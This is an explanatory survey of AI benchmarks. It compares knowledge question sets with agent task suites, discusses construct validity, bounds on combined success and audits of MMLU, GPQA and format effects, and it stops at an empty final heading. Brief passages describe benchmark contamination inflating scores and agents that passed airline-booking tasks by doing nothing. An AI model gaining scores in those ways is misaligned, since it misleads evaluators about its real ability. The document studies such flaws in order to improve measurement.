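# Knowledge Tests, Agent Tests and Benchmarks That Combine Domain Expertise with Research Work

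## The two kinds of benchmark and what each is said to leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems and find out where they fail. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks for large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most tests of whether such a model could help with scientific or other professional work either examine what it knows or give it a computer and a job to finish. Since 2024 a growing number of researchers have argued that neither kind measures the ability to do research, and have built tests meant to require both expert knowledge and practical work.

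A static knowledge benchmark is a set of self-contained questions. The model answers each one in a single reply, with nothing to explore or act on. Well-known examples are MMLU, which covers many school and professional subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These benchmarks become less useful over time through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. School science exams had reached that point by 2022, when Wang, Jansen and colleagues noted in *ScienceWorld* that top models answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data, which raises the model's score without improving its ability. Ni and colleagues count contamination among the main faults of current benchmarks.

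An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it uses a tool, reads the result and acts again. The software around the model, which gives it tools, memory and instructions, is called a harness or scaffold. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built a small harness for *ResearchClawBench* (2026), its benchmark of scientific research tasks. This harness lets a model search the web, read and edit files and run commands, and it condenses the record of earlier steps when that record grows too long. The choice of harness can change a score greatly. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on 98 science tasks in two harnesses. Gemini averaged 37.59 points in OpenAI's Codex and 22.12 in Anthropic's Claude Code, whereas GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex.

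An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that an agent must complete in an environment such as a terminal, a browser or a code repository. In SWE-bench, the agent resolves real issues from software projects on GitHub. In WebArena, it shops or looks up a phone number on simulated websites. The same agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so testers usually run each task several times. Engineers at Anthropic call each attempt a trial and the logic that scores it a grader.

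Domain expertise means the facts, methods and judgement that a trained practitioner of a field has and an intelligent outsider lacks. Research ability means the ability to reach a defensible answer to an open question by choosing methods, handling evidence and revising. Research has no settled definition. Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *DiscoveryWorld*, found a precise definition of scientific discovery elusive and took it to mean the whole process that human scientists go through when working on a problem. *ResearchClawBench* lists the steps as reviewing literature, processing raw data, designing and running experiments, making figures and writing a report, all on the same open question.

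### An invented example

In an invented example, a laboratory wants to know which genes behave differently in people with a certain disease. It takes blood from six patients and six healthy donors and measures gene expression, meaning how active each gene is in each sample. The output is a table of counts with one row per gene and one column per sample. A separate sheet records the donor's sex and whether they were a patient for each sample. While filling in the sheet, a technician swapped the labels for a male patient's sample and a healthy woman's sample.

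The swap weakens the answer without causing an error message. Each group of six now contains one sample from the other group, so the measured difference between the groups shrinks, on average, to two-thirds of the true difference, and the values within each group vary more. Some genes that really do differ will not reach statistical significance. Biologists routinely check for swaps using sex-linked genes. The gene XIST is very active in women's cells and nearly silent in men's, and genes on the Y chromosome show the reverse pattern. A "male" sample with high XIST, alongside a "female" sample with active Y-chromosome genes, suggests a swap.

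A test writer could turn this case into a multiple-choice question: which gene, if highly active in a blood sample labelled male, most strongly suggests a labelling error? The options are XIST, ACTB, GAPDH and TP53. A model that knows enough biology picks XIST, but its answer doesn't show whether it would have thought to check for a labelling error without being prompted.

A coding task on the same files might start from a script that compares the two groups but crashes because the table and the sheet list the samples in different orders. The agent must repair the script so that it writes a results file, and an automatic test checks that the file exists and has the right columns. An agent that knows no biology can pass this test with a file that still contains the technician's mistake.

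In a combined task, the agent receives the table and the sheet and is asked which genes differ between patients and healthy donors. The instructions do not mention labels. To do well, the agent has to think of the check, run it, decide whether to switch the two labels back or leave both samples out, repeat the comparison and report what it did. The grader compares the agent's gene list with the list that the correct labels give, and looks for a warning about the two samples. An agent that programs well can still fail by running a correct analysis on the wrong labels, and one that knows the subject can fail by listing the genes that textbooks connect with the disease without opening the table. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark of long bioinformatics studies, records failures similar to the second kind, in which agents wrote a generic answer from memory when the task called for a result specific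 to the dataset.

Some real benchmarks resemble the invented case. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) includes a comparison of gene expression between groups. According to Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), Genentech and Roche built some of the tasks in their CompBioBench by scrambling or removing the descriptive records of real datasets. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) used a similar method outside science in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*. They seeded the source files of management-consulting tasks with misnamed products, conflicting units and footnotes that contradict the text.

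### The complaint

Critics make much the same argument about what question sets leave out. TruthInsight-AI wrote in *TruthInsightBench* (2026) that strong results on sets such as GPQA establish "scientific literacy rather than research conduct". A model answering such questions receives no raw data and does not have to choose a research question, run an analysis, test a hypothesis or write up a finding.

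Criticisms of agent tasks vary more. Zhang and colleagues credit general agent benchmarks with rigorous automatic checking, but object that their tasks come mainly from software, the web and everyday computing. Asthana and colleagues write that such benchmarks target tool use, browsing and multi-step reasoning "but not domain-expert research". In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) also criticise benchmarks made specifically for research agents, which they say stress "technical execution over researcher-like qualities". The qualities they mean are methodological rigour, awareness of uncertainty and responsible judgement.

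These objections concern different gaps. In the invented case, knowing what XIST does is field knowledge. Suspecting the sample sheet is closer to a habit of mind, which a good chemist or economist might have without having heard of XIST. Domain expertise, as defined above, covers both a practitioner's knowledge and judgement, but improving one may do nothing for the other. An agent with a biology handbook would know about XIST but might still trust the labels.

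Few of the critics want to retire the older tests. Anthropic calls knowledge and reasoning a vital measure of scientific capability but holds that many real scientific tasks demand more. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) still consider exam-style tests the right tool for what those tests measure. But they are concerned that most science benchmarks, including agent tasks, look little like the vague requests with many attached files that scientists actually send. They call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test score reflects the ability its users take it to measure.

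### How the complaint developed

In *ScienceWorld*, an early version of this argument, Wang, Jansen and colleagues observed that models could easily state the electrical conductivity of a known material but struggled to carry out an experiment on an unknown one. They built a simulated house and workshop where an agent had to test a material's conductivity by wiring it into a circuit and seeing whether a bulb lit. A model with 1.5 million parameters trained in the simulation outperformed one with 11 billion parameters trained on science questions and recorded demonstrations. The tasks were at elementary-school level, so the result supported a distinction between answering and doing but did not bear on expertise.

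The complaint took its present shape in 2024, when researchers released several benchmarks that tested agents on science beyond school level. In June, Jansen and colleagues released DiscoveryWorld, a virtual world in which agents form hypotheses, run experiments and act on what they find. They contrasted it with WebArena's everyday errands and ScienceWorld's elementary exercises. In August, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *BLADE* that existing tests of data analysis had agents compute the mean of a column or improve a machine-learning model, and needed little outside scientific knowledge. Their ideal benchmark would test four abilities together: understanding what the data stand for, bringing in knowledge of the field, reasoning over many steps, and telling justifiable analytical choices from unjustifiable ones.

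*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) followed in October with 102 tasks from 44 published papers, and nine subject experts checked the tasks. The motive was somewhat different. The makers of The AI Scientist had recently announced that their system could automate research from idea to finished paper, and Chen and colleagues wanted evidence on the separate steps before anyone believed such broad claims.

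By 2026, the builders of new benchmarks were making the complaint about those from 2024. *ResearchClawBench* faults DiscoveryWorld for replacing real problems with a simulated world, and ScienceAgentBench for covering only local skills such as coding and data analysis. *TruthInsightBench* faults ResearchClawBench for scoring agents against the findings of a known paper. The papers on ResearchClawBench, TruthInsightBench and SciWorkBench each include a comparison table in which only the new benchmark gets full marks in every column. Most people making the complaint are offering a replacement, which is a reason to check it against evidence they did not select. However, a review of the field, *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026), similarly cautions that success at answering questions or executing analyses does not establish usefulness in the laboratory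 or the clinic.

### Two properties and three claims

In this argument, domain expertise and agent work are separate properties of a test, so a benchmark can have either, both or neither. HellaSwag has neither. It tests common sense about everyday situations, and Ni and colleagues describe it as trivial for people and deliberately hard for the models of 2019. BioMysteryBench has both. Anthropic had domain experts write its 99 questions around real biological datasets, and the agent works on them using analysis software and public databases.

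| | Little domain expertise needed | Domain expertise needed |
|---|---|---|
| **One reply is enough** | HellaSwag: pick the sensible continuation of an everyday situation | GPQA: answer a graduate-level science question |
| **Agent work needed** | WebArena: find a phone number or shop online | BioMysteryBench: work out from expression data which gene an experimenter disabled |

The boundaries between the grid's cells are not sharp. *SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of scientific search, grades other tests on a scale and rates the web-research benchmark BrowseComp low on scientific knowledge and reasoning. SWE-bench would fit poorly in the lower left cell because software engineering has its own experts. When critics say that agent tasks need no expertise, they mean expertise outside computing. Whether a task belongs in the lower right cell also depends on the model. Anthropic found that Claude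 sometimes used its stored knowledge to recognise a pattern in the data where human experts had to run an algorithm or consult a database, so a task that requires both kinds of work from a person may require less of it from a model.

The complaint rests on three claims that evidence can test. The first is that a high score on a question set is weak evidence that a model can do research. This claim would need to be weakened if models that lead on question sets also reliably led on research tasks. The second is that an agent can pass agent tasks without expertise in a field such as biology or law, and the third is that its score is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do research in that field. Reading the tasks can show what expertise they require, but only results can show how well the scores predict research performance.

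Combined tasks are said to measure something that a knowledge score and an agent score together would miss. This claim needs more evidence than the criticisms of the two older kinds of test, and it could be false even if those criticisms are right. Models that pick XIST in the quiz and repair the script in the coding task might also catch the swapped labels nearly every time. A laboratory choosing a model could then run the two cheap tests and skip the expensive combined one.

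## Why two separate scores do not give a combined one

A laboratory that skips the combined test has to use a model's knowledge score and agent score to work out how often the model would finish tasks that need both knowledge and agent skills. The two scores set limits on that success rate only if the model would show the same knowledge and agent skills in the combined tasks as it did in the separate tests, and if the combined tasks need nothing else. Both conditions are hard to check without running the combined tasks.

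### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the idea of construct validity for psychology, where no one can directly observe a trait such as intelligence. AI researchers have much the same problem with "reasoning" or "research ability".

A benchmark's construct validity depends on whether its tasks require the ability being measured and whether its scores predict performance elsewhere. The psychologist Susan Embretson separated these two aspects in 1983 as construct representation and nomothetic span, a distinction that *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) applies to language models. A test can have one without the other. A spelling test requires no biology, yet it could rank models correctly on biological research if larger models were better at both. The quiz question about XIST does require biology,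 but questions like it might be poor predictors of which agents check their sample sheets. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objected to treating different kinds of validity as substitutes for one another and wanted a single judgement about what a score means.

Many benchmark builders offer no evidence that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers accepted even an author's suggestion that the design captured what users want. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without formal peer review, so it does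 not show how good the newest combined tests are.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws the harsher conclusion, from the same review, that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes too far, because a test may still be good even if its builder never justified it.

Bean and colleagues also recommend that benchmark builders measure each part of a complex ability separately. This is sensible for finding out why a model fails, but it leaves open how to combine the separate scores into a measure of the whole ability.

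### The range that two scores allow

Suppose every task in a set requires both knowledge and execution. An agent has the relevant knowledge for a share *a* of the tasks and carries out the work well enough on a share *b*. It succeeds only on tasks that meet both conditions, so its success rate is at most the smaller share, min(*a*, *b*).

The lower limit comes from counting failures. The agent lacks knowledge on a share 1 − *a* and fails in execution on a share 1 − *b*. At worst these are entirely different tasks, and the failures add up to 2 − *a* − *b*, which leaves *a* + *b* − 1 for success. A share can't be negative, so the full result is:

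max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ success rate ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

On 100 tasks with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.80, the agent lacks the knowledge for 5 tasks and fails in execution on 20. It completes 80 tasks if the 5 are among the 20, and 75 if the two groups don't overlap. If the failures are independent, it completes 100 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 76 tasks on average.

The range is this narrow because one of the scores is close to 1. With two scores of 0.50, the combined score could be anywhere from 0 to 0.50.

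Multiplying the two scores to get a combined one assumes that they are independent. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, multiplies in the same way to estimate the combined effect of faults in an agent evaluation. If flawed tasks remove 30% of the valid signal, simulated users 20% and unreliable graders 25%, Caban's calculation leaves at most 42%. But if each loss is a share of the original signal, 25% remains when the losses don't overlap and 70% when they overlap as much as possible. Caban presents the model as a heuristic, not a theorem.

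The upper limit on the agent's success assumes that the tasks need both abilities, so a combined score of 0.90 in the example would suggest that the agent could do some tasks without one of them, or was better at it on those tasks than on the separate test. The lower limit assumes that knowledge and execution together are enough to complete the tasks.

### When the combined score is too low

If the agent in the example scored 0.50, well below the lower limit of 0.75, there would be two possible explanations. Either the separate scores do not carry over to these tasks, or the tasks need something else as well. (A score of 0.72 would show very little, since the sampling error on 100 tasks is about four percentage points.)

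A model that scores well on a knowledge test may still be unable to apply that knowledge. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. A language model might misunderstand haikus in a way that no person would, so a correct definition is weaker evidence that it understands them. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Yet on concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed about 40% of the time when they had to write an example or edit one. These rates are out of date, since the models were of GPT-4o's generation, but the argument about exams doesn't depend on them.

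A question can become harder for a model when the prompt also contains other questions. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several into one prompt. With ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. Models generally did less reasoning on each question as the number of questions grew. In another test, with random groups of six questions, Opus 5's accuracy fell by less than one point.

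Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one agent benchmark. A score that includes such passes doesn't measure how often agents carry out tasks successfully.

The other explanation is that combined tasks require an ability that neither separate test measures. The most obvious candidate is knowing when a fact applies. An agent lacks this ability if it knows about XIST and can plot its activity but never suspects that the sample labels might be wrong.

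In a much simpler setting, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that a combined task can require a skill that separate tests miss. Models were nearly perfect at looking up a number in a list and at adding two numbers, but did worse when they had to look up numbers and add each one to a running total. Sinha and colleagues traced most of the trouble to keeping track of the total, which neither of the separate tests had required.

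### The effect of task length

A low combined score may come from occasional errors adding up over a long study, even if the agent has every ability the study needs. Suppose a study involves twenty expert decisions and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, the chance of getting all twenty right is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

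An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*, so small differences in *p* can have a large effect over many steps. At 99% per step, the chance of getting twenty steps in a row right is 82%. Two models with almost equal scores on a nearly saturated quiz could therefore differ widely on long tasks.

The 36% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If the agent caught and repaired half of its errors, the figure would be about 60%. If errors tended to cluster in the same runs, it could be higher still. If we don't assume the errors are independent, an agent that gets each of twenty decisions right 95% of the time could have any overall success rate from 0 to 95%.

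Sinha and colleagues tested whether the length of a task alone could make a model fail. They gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total, so the models needed no outside knowledge and no plan of their own. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Models did much better with reasoning, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

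### Telling the explanations apart

A graph of success against task length can't distinguish between these explanations. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably declines during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the graph can't establish this decline either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

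Repeated runs are more informative because they can show whether an agent fails at random or on the same tasks each time. Suppose an agent scores 36% overall. If its failures are random and all the tasks are equally hard, two runs of the same task will both succeed about 13% of the time. If instead it always solves the same 36% of the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed 36% of the time. Real results seem to lie between these cases. The evaluation organisation METR has run many agents several times on the same tasks. In an analysis cited by Zhao, 83% of those sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Consistent failure still doesn't identify the cause, since a task may be consistently hard because it is long.

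For that, testers need to record which decisions went wrong. Random slips should be scattered through the work, whereas a missing ability should cause failures at the same decisions again and again. A tester could then change one thing at a time:

- **Shorten the task.** Give the agent correct work up to the difficult decision and let it continue from there. If it now succeeds, length was probably the problem.
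- **Supply the missing idea.** Keep the whole task but mention that some samples may be mislabelled. If the score rises into the predicted range, the agent had the knowledge and skill but did not see that they applied.

Zhao ran a controlled version of the length test on chains of simple arithmetic. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. The early steps were identical, so the added length made them harder. Most of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. This result casts doubt on the twenty-decision calculation, which assumes that a 95% success rate on short questions also holds in a long study.

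Outsiders can't make most of these comparisons from published averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results on every item.

### Why an average hides a missing ability

Conjunctive scoring gives credit only when both abilities are present. Compensatory scoring lets strength in one make up for weakness in the other, and an ordinary average works this way. These three invented models all average 0.60:

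| | Knowledge | Execution | Average | Possible success on tasks needing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Model C | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Someone choosing by the average would see no difference between the three models, although Model A might complete more than twice as many tasks as either of the others. A model with perfect knowledge and no ability to act would average 0.50 and complete nothing. On tasks that need both, the success rate can be at most the lower of the two scores, and the average is never below that.

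Some other averages fall further when scores are uneven. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated a published score for GPT-5 that covered ten mental abilities. The ordinary average was 58%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, was 16%, mainly because GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories. A single zero would normally make the geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, and the 16% depends on the number chosen. A geometric mean is also not a success rate. Model B's would be 0.49, almost double the highest success rate it could achieve.

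However, one ability can sometimes make up for a lack of the other. An agent that doesn't know about XIST may find it by searching for ways to detect mislabelled samples. Stored knowledge can also replace an analysis, as it sometimes did for Claude in Anthropic's tests. On such tasks, strict conjunctive scoring, which requires both abilities, would underestimate the agent.

### The case for a useful predictor

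A test can be useful even if its tasks look nothing like the work people care about. Cronbach and Meehl describe the usual way to check, which is to give the test, obtain an independent measure of the outcome for the same subjects, and calculate the correlation. If GPQA had ranked ten models in the same order as their performance on a laboratory's own data analysis, the laboratory would have a good reason to use GPQA to assess an eleventh model, even though GPQA contains no data to analyse.

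But separate scores may rank models well and still give a bad forecast of how many combined tasks they will complete. If every model completed half as many as its scores implied, the ranking could be perfect while the laboratory expected twice as much finished work as it got. The ranking may also be unreliable when the laboratory needs it most, which is when choosing between two models of the same size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that abilities estimated from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. A test that predicts well because larger models are better at everything won't help much with that choice.

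The two questions about validity can have opposite answers in the same data. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined benchmarks of professional and agent work on a public leaderboard. These benchmarks did not stand out statistically as measuring a separate ability. Yet several underlying abilities predicted their scores better than one general ability did, at least with the best-fitting prediction methods. Zhu argues that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should state which kind of test supports the claim.

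## Audits of question sets: recall, reasoning and the effect of format

A laboratory forecasting combined performance would usually take its knowledge score from MMLU or GPQA. Researchers disagree about what the questions in these sets require. A model might choose the right option by remembering a fact, reasoning, or noticing which option looks most plausible.

### How experts and non-experts score

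*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including formal logic, business ethics and professional medicine. It reports that crowd workers with no special training answered 34.5% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. It estimates expert accuracy at about 89.8%, based partly on the results of strong candidates in real exams, such as the 87% that people at the 95th percentile reach on US medical licensing exams, and on educated guesses where no such results existed. By early 2025, models had passed this estimate, scoring above 90% according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025).

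*MMLU-Pro* (2024) makes MMLU harder by removing trivial and faulty questions, adding ones that need more reasoning, and offering ten options instead of four, which lowers the score expected from random guessing to 10%.

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 questions and tried to make them "Google-proof", meaning that a skilled outsider could not find the answers by searching the web. According to *Teaching LLM to Reason* (2025), the aim was to test and develop ways for human experts to oversee AI systems that may surpass them. A physicist who can't answer a chemistry question even with the web is in much the same position as someone supervising a system that knows more than they do. For this purpose, the questions must be hard and have answers that specialists can confirm, but they don't need to resemble research.

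The checking was unusually thorough. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that several experts reviewed each question and that experts also tried one another's questions, which confirmed that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. Experts scored 65% on questions in their own field, while skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%.

Most published GPQA scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts as scores on this subset, but they seem to be scores on the full set. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the subset includes only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that no more than one in three non-experts did, so the non-experts' average on Diamond can't be above a third. labindex, a site that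 collects benchmark results, gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. That figure probably overstates experts' ability, since the questions were selected partly because experts had answered them correctly.

The best models now score well above 81.3%. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. First and third place are less than two questions apart. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis lists a slightly higher score, 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

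### A statistical audit of MMLU

Paquin and Jain used statistics to work out what MMLU measures. They took the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, which anyone can download, to all 14,042 test questions. They then estimated how difficult each question was for models, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts test-takers and questions on one scale. In their version, the chance of a correct answer is:

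P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model whose ability is one unit higher than the difficulty has a 73% chance when *a* is 1 and an 88% chance when *a* is 2.

To find out what makes a question difficult, they ran a regression that predicted *b* from nine features of the question's wording. Two features use logical connectives, conditionals and mathematical symbols to estimate how much step-by-step reasoning the question needs. Two others, the density of names and the rarity of the words, are meant to measure how much factual recall it needs. The rest cover grammar, abstractness, nested meaning and negation.

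They also split the questions into STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and all others, following a division by MMLU's creators. They assumed that STEM questions generally need more reasoning and the others more recall. About 78% of the questions are non-STEM. They found that STEM and non-STEM ability were statistically distinguishable, and concluded that the overall score mainly reflects a model's "factual retrieval capacity rather than its reasoning ability".

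Paquin and Jain's own figures give this conclusion only weak support. The estimated correlation between STEM and non-STEM ability was 0.965, which means that either one accounts for about 93% of the variation in the other. The correlation may be this high partly because the models ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters. Recall and reasoning are barely distinguishable in this data, though that doesn't prove they are one ability. The split is also a rough proxy, as Paquin and Jain acknowledge. College biology counts as STEM although it takes a lot of memorising, and formal logic counts as non-STEM.

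The nine text features explained only 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. A language-processing model that read each whole question with its options explained about 13%, roughly as much as the subject's name alone. These methods therefore don't explain most of what makes an MMLU question hard for a model, so the audit can't be used to classify that difficulty as recall or reasoning.

The features that did matter don't fit the conclusion well. The depth of the reasoning chain was related to difficulty about as strongly in STEM questions as in non-STEM ones. The density of names, one of the two signs of factual recall, predicted difficulty in STEM but had almost no relation to it in other subjects, where recall should matter most. Paquin and Jain suggest that names add constraints to a STEM problem but help recall in other subjects. If so, name density can't measure recall in both.

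They also warn that choosing models by overall MMLU score could mislead someone who needs strong reasoning, because 11 of the top 50 models overall were not in the top 50 for STEM. However, they found that ranking models on random groups of 19 subjects, the number in STEM, displaced just as many from the top 50. The warning applies better to a few unusual models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which was much stronger in STEM than its performance in other subjects would suggest.

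*MMLU-Pro* provides better evidence that MMLU relies heavily on recall. Models did better on the MMLU-Pro questions when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly, but such reasoning had not helped on the original MMLU. Most of the original questions therefore probably need few steps. The comparison used models from 2024 or earlier, but it tests the role of reasoning more directly than a regression on wording does.

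### The same questions with and without options

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but scientists rarely have a list of possible results to choose from. Measuring the effect of this format requires asking the same question in multiple-choice and open form. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* with SDABench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis. It has 6,000 questions about synthetic datasets and 527 about real ones, each in both forms. Most of the wrong options come from changing a variable or a step in the correct calculation.

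GPT-5.4 scored 66.6% on the multiple-choice versions of the synthetic test questions and 58.3% on the open versions. Guessing alone could produce a gap of that size. A model that can work out 58.3% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest should score about 69% (58.3 + 41.7/4).

Scores differ greatly between types of analysis, which the overall scores do not show. The last column of this table gives the multiple-choice score that GPT-5.4 would have reached if guessing were the only difference between formats.

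| Type of analysis | Open answer | Multiple choice | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: summarise the measurements | 94.8% | 93.5% | 96.1% |
| Inferential: test a claim about a wider population | 67.3% | 78.5% | 75.4% |
| Exploratory: look for patterns | 53.8% | 45.5% | 65.3% |
| Predictive: estimate unseen values | 34.5% | 58.3% | 50.9% |
| Causal: estimate the effect of an intervention | 52.8% | 40.8% | 64.6% |
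| Mechanistic: explain the process behind a result | 47.0% | 83.0% | 60.3% |

Answer options helped GPT-5.4 most on questions about mechanisms, probably because recognising a plausible explanation is easier than constructing one. On causal and exploratory questions, it did worse with options than without them. Shi and colleagues suspect that visible options can lead a model to match surface patterns instead of doing the analysis. Each pair of questions uses the same data and has the same answer, so the format is the likely cause of these differences, apart from any errors in grading the open answers. Relying on the multiple-choice scores would therefore mean overrating GPT-5.4 at explaining mechanisms and underrating it at estimating causes.

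Shi and colleagues also classified the first mistake in each wrong analysis. Weaker models often picked the wrong variables. Stronger ones usually understood the question but chose an unsuitable method or misjudged how the variables were related. In biology, models often identified the right entities but then applied a generic statistical procedure instead of the field's own. This resembles the complaint that knowing facts about a field is different from knowing how its practitioners work, though the questions still specified what to analyse.

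A model may also be able to answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Hiding the question and checking whether the model still beats chance would test this directly, but the MMLU audit offers only indirect evidence. Paquin and Jain found that features of the options predicted difficulty about twice as well as features of the question's wording. Questions were easier when the right option resembled the question more closely than the wrong ones did, and harder when a wrong option closely resembled the right one. A model may therefore get some questions right by matching words, but the audit doesn't show how many.

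Test makers can use the same effect to make a question set harder. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes MMLU-Robust, which adds plausible wrong options to the questions in MMLU-Pro. The science in the questions stays the same, so a lower score on MMLU-Robust wouldn't mean that a model knew less.

### When the content changes as well

Scores fall more when researchers change the questions along with the format, but these larger falls are harder to explain. LAB-Bench, released in 2024, was a mostly multiple-choice test of practical biology skills, such as reading figures, finding errors in laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with more than 1,900 harder tasks. Across the task families that both benchmarks cover, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2.

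Format probably explains some of this drop, because the new tasks require open answers. The loss of lucky guesses can't explain all of it, since guessing adds at most 25 points on a four-option test. Most of the questions are also new, and many require the model to open a file or find a source that LAB-Bench would have put in the prompt. The overall comparison can't separate these causes.

In one part of LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues isolated a cause of lower scores. They asked questions about figures and tables with an image of the figure or table, with the whole paper, or with no source, so that the model had to find the paper itself. Frontier models were already good at reading a figure or table when given an image of it, but scores fell when they were given the whole paper and fell again when they were given no source. The format didn't change, so the need to locate the information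 must account for the fall.

The results were similar for DNA sequences. Models that could open the files did nearly as well when the sequence was in a file as when it was in the prompt, but all the models did very poorly when they had to retrieve it from a source. These tasks involve some of the work that agent benchmarks test, so a low score on LABBench2 doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks biological knowledge.

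*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SDE, a benchmark that changes the content of the questions but keeps a conventional format. Specialists broke research projects that interested them into 43 recurring scenarios, such as planning how to synthesise a molecule, and produced 1,125 questions from these scenarios. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, but on SDE it scored 75% in materials science, 69% in biology, and 60% in both chemistry and physics.

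The gap seems to come from content and difficulty together. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning chemical syntheses but only 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum. Human experts cannot solve some scenarios without software, so a low score on those may mean only that the task is unsuitable for anyone working without tools. Format is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because SDE uses multiple-choice and short-answer questions, although the short answers remove some lucky guesses.

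Questions taken from real projects should predict success in those projects better than general science questions do. Song and colleagues checked this with eight projects in which a model proposed candidates and improved them using feedback, usually from a simulation. Scores on the questions and the projects often agreed. For example, models that predicted molecular properties well also optimised molecules well.

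But question scores did not always match project results. Models scored poorly on questions about transition metal complexes, yet three of them found the most polarisable complex among 1.37 million within 100 proposals. They scored well on questions about planning syntheses but struggled to produce valid multi-step routes. GPT-4o did better on the synthesis project than the newer GPT-5. The feedback may have made up for missing knowledge in the metal project, while long synthesis routes left more room for invalid steps. The models are more than a year old and Song and colleagues used only one search strategy, so the ranking of models matters less than these mismatches. The mismatches support the claim that a good question score is weak evidence of research ability.

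### Faulty answer keys

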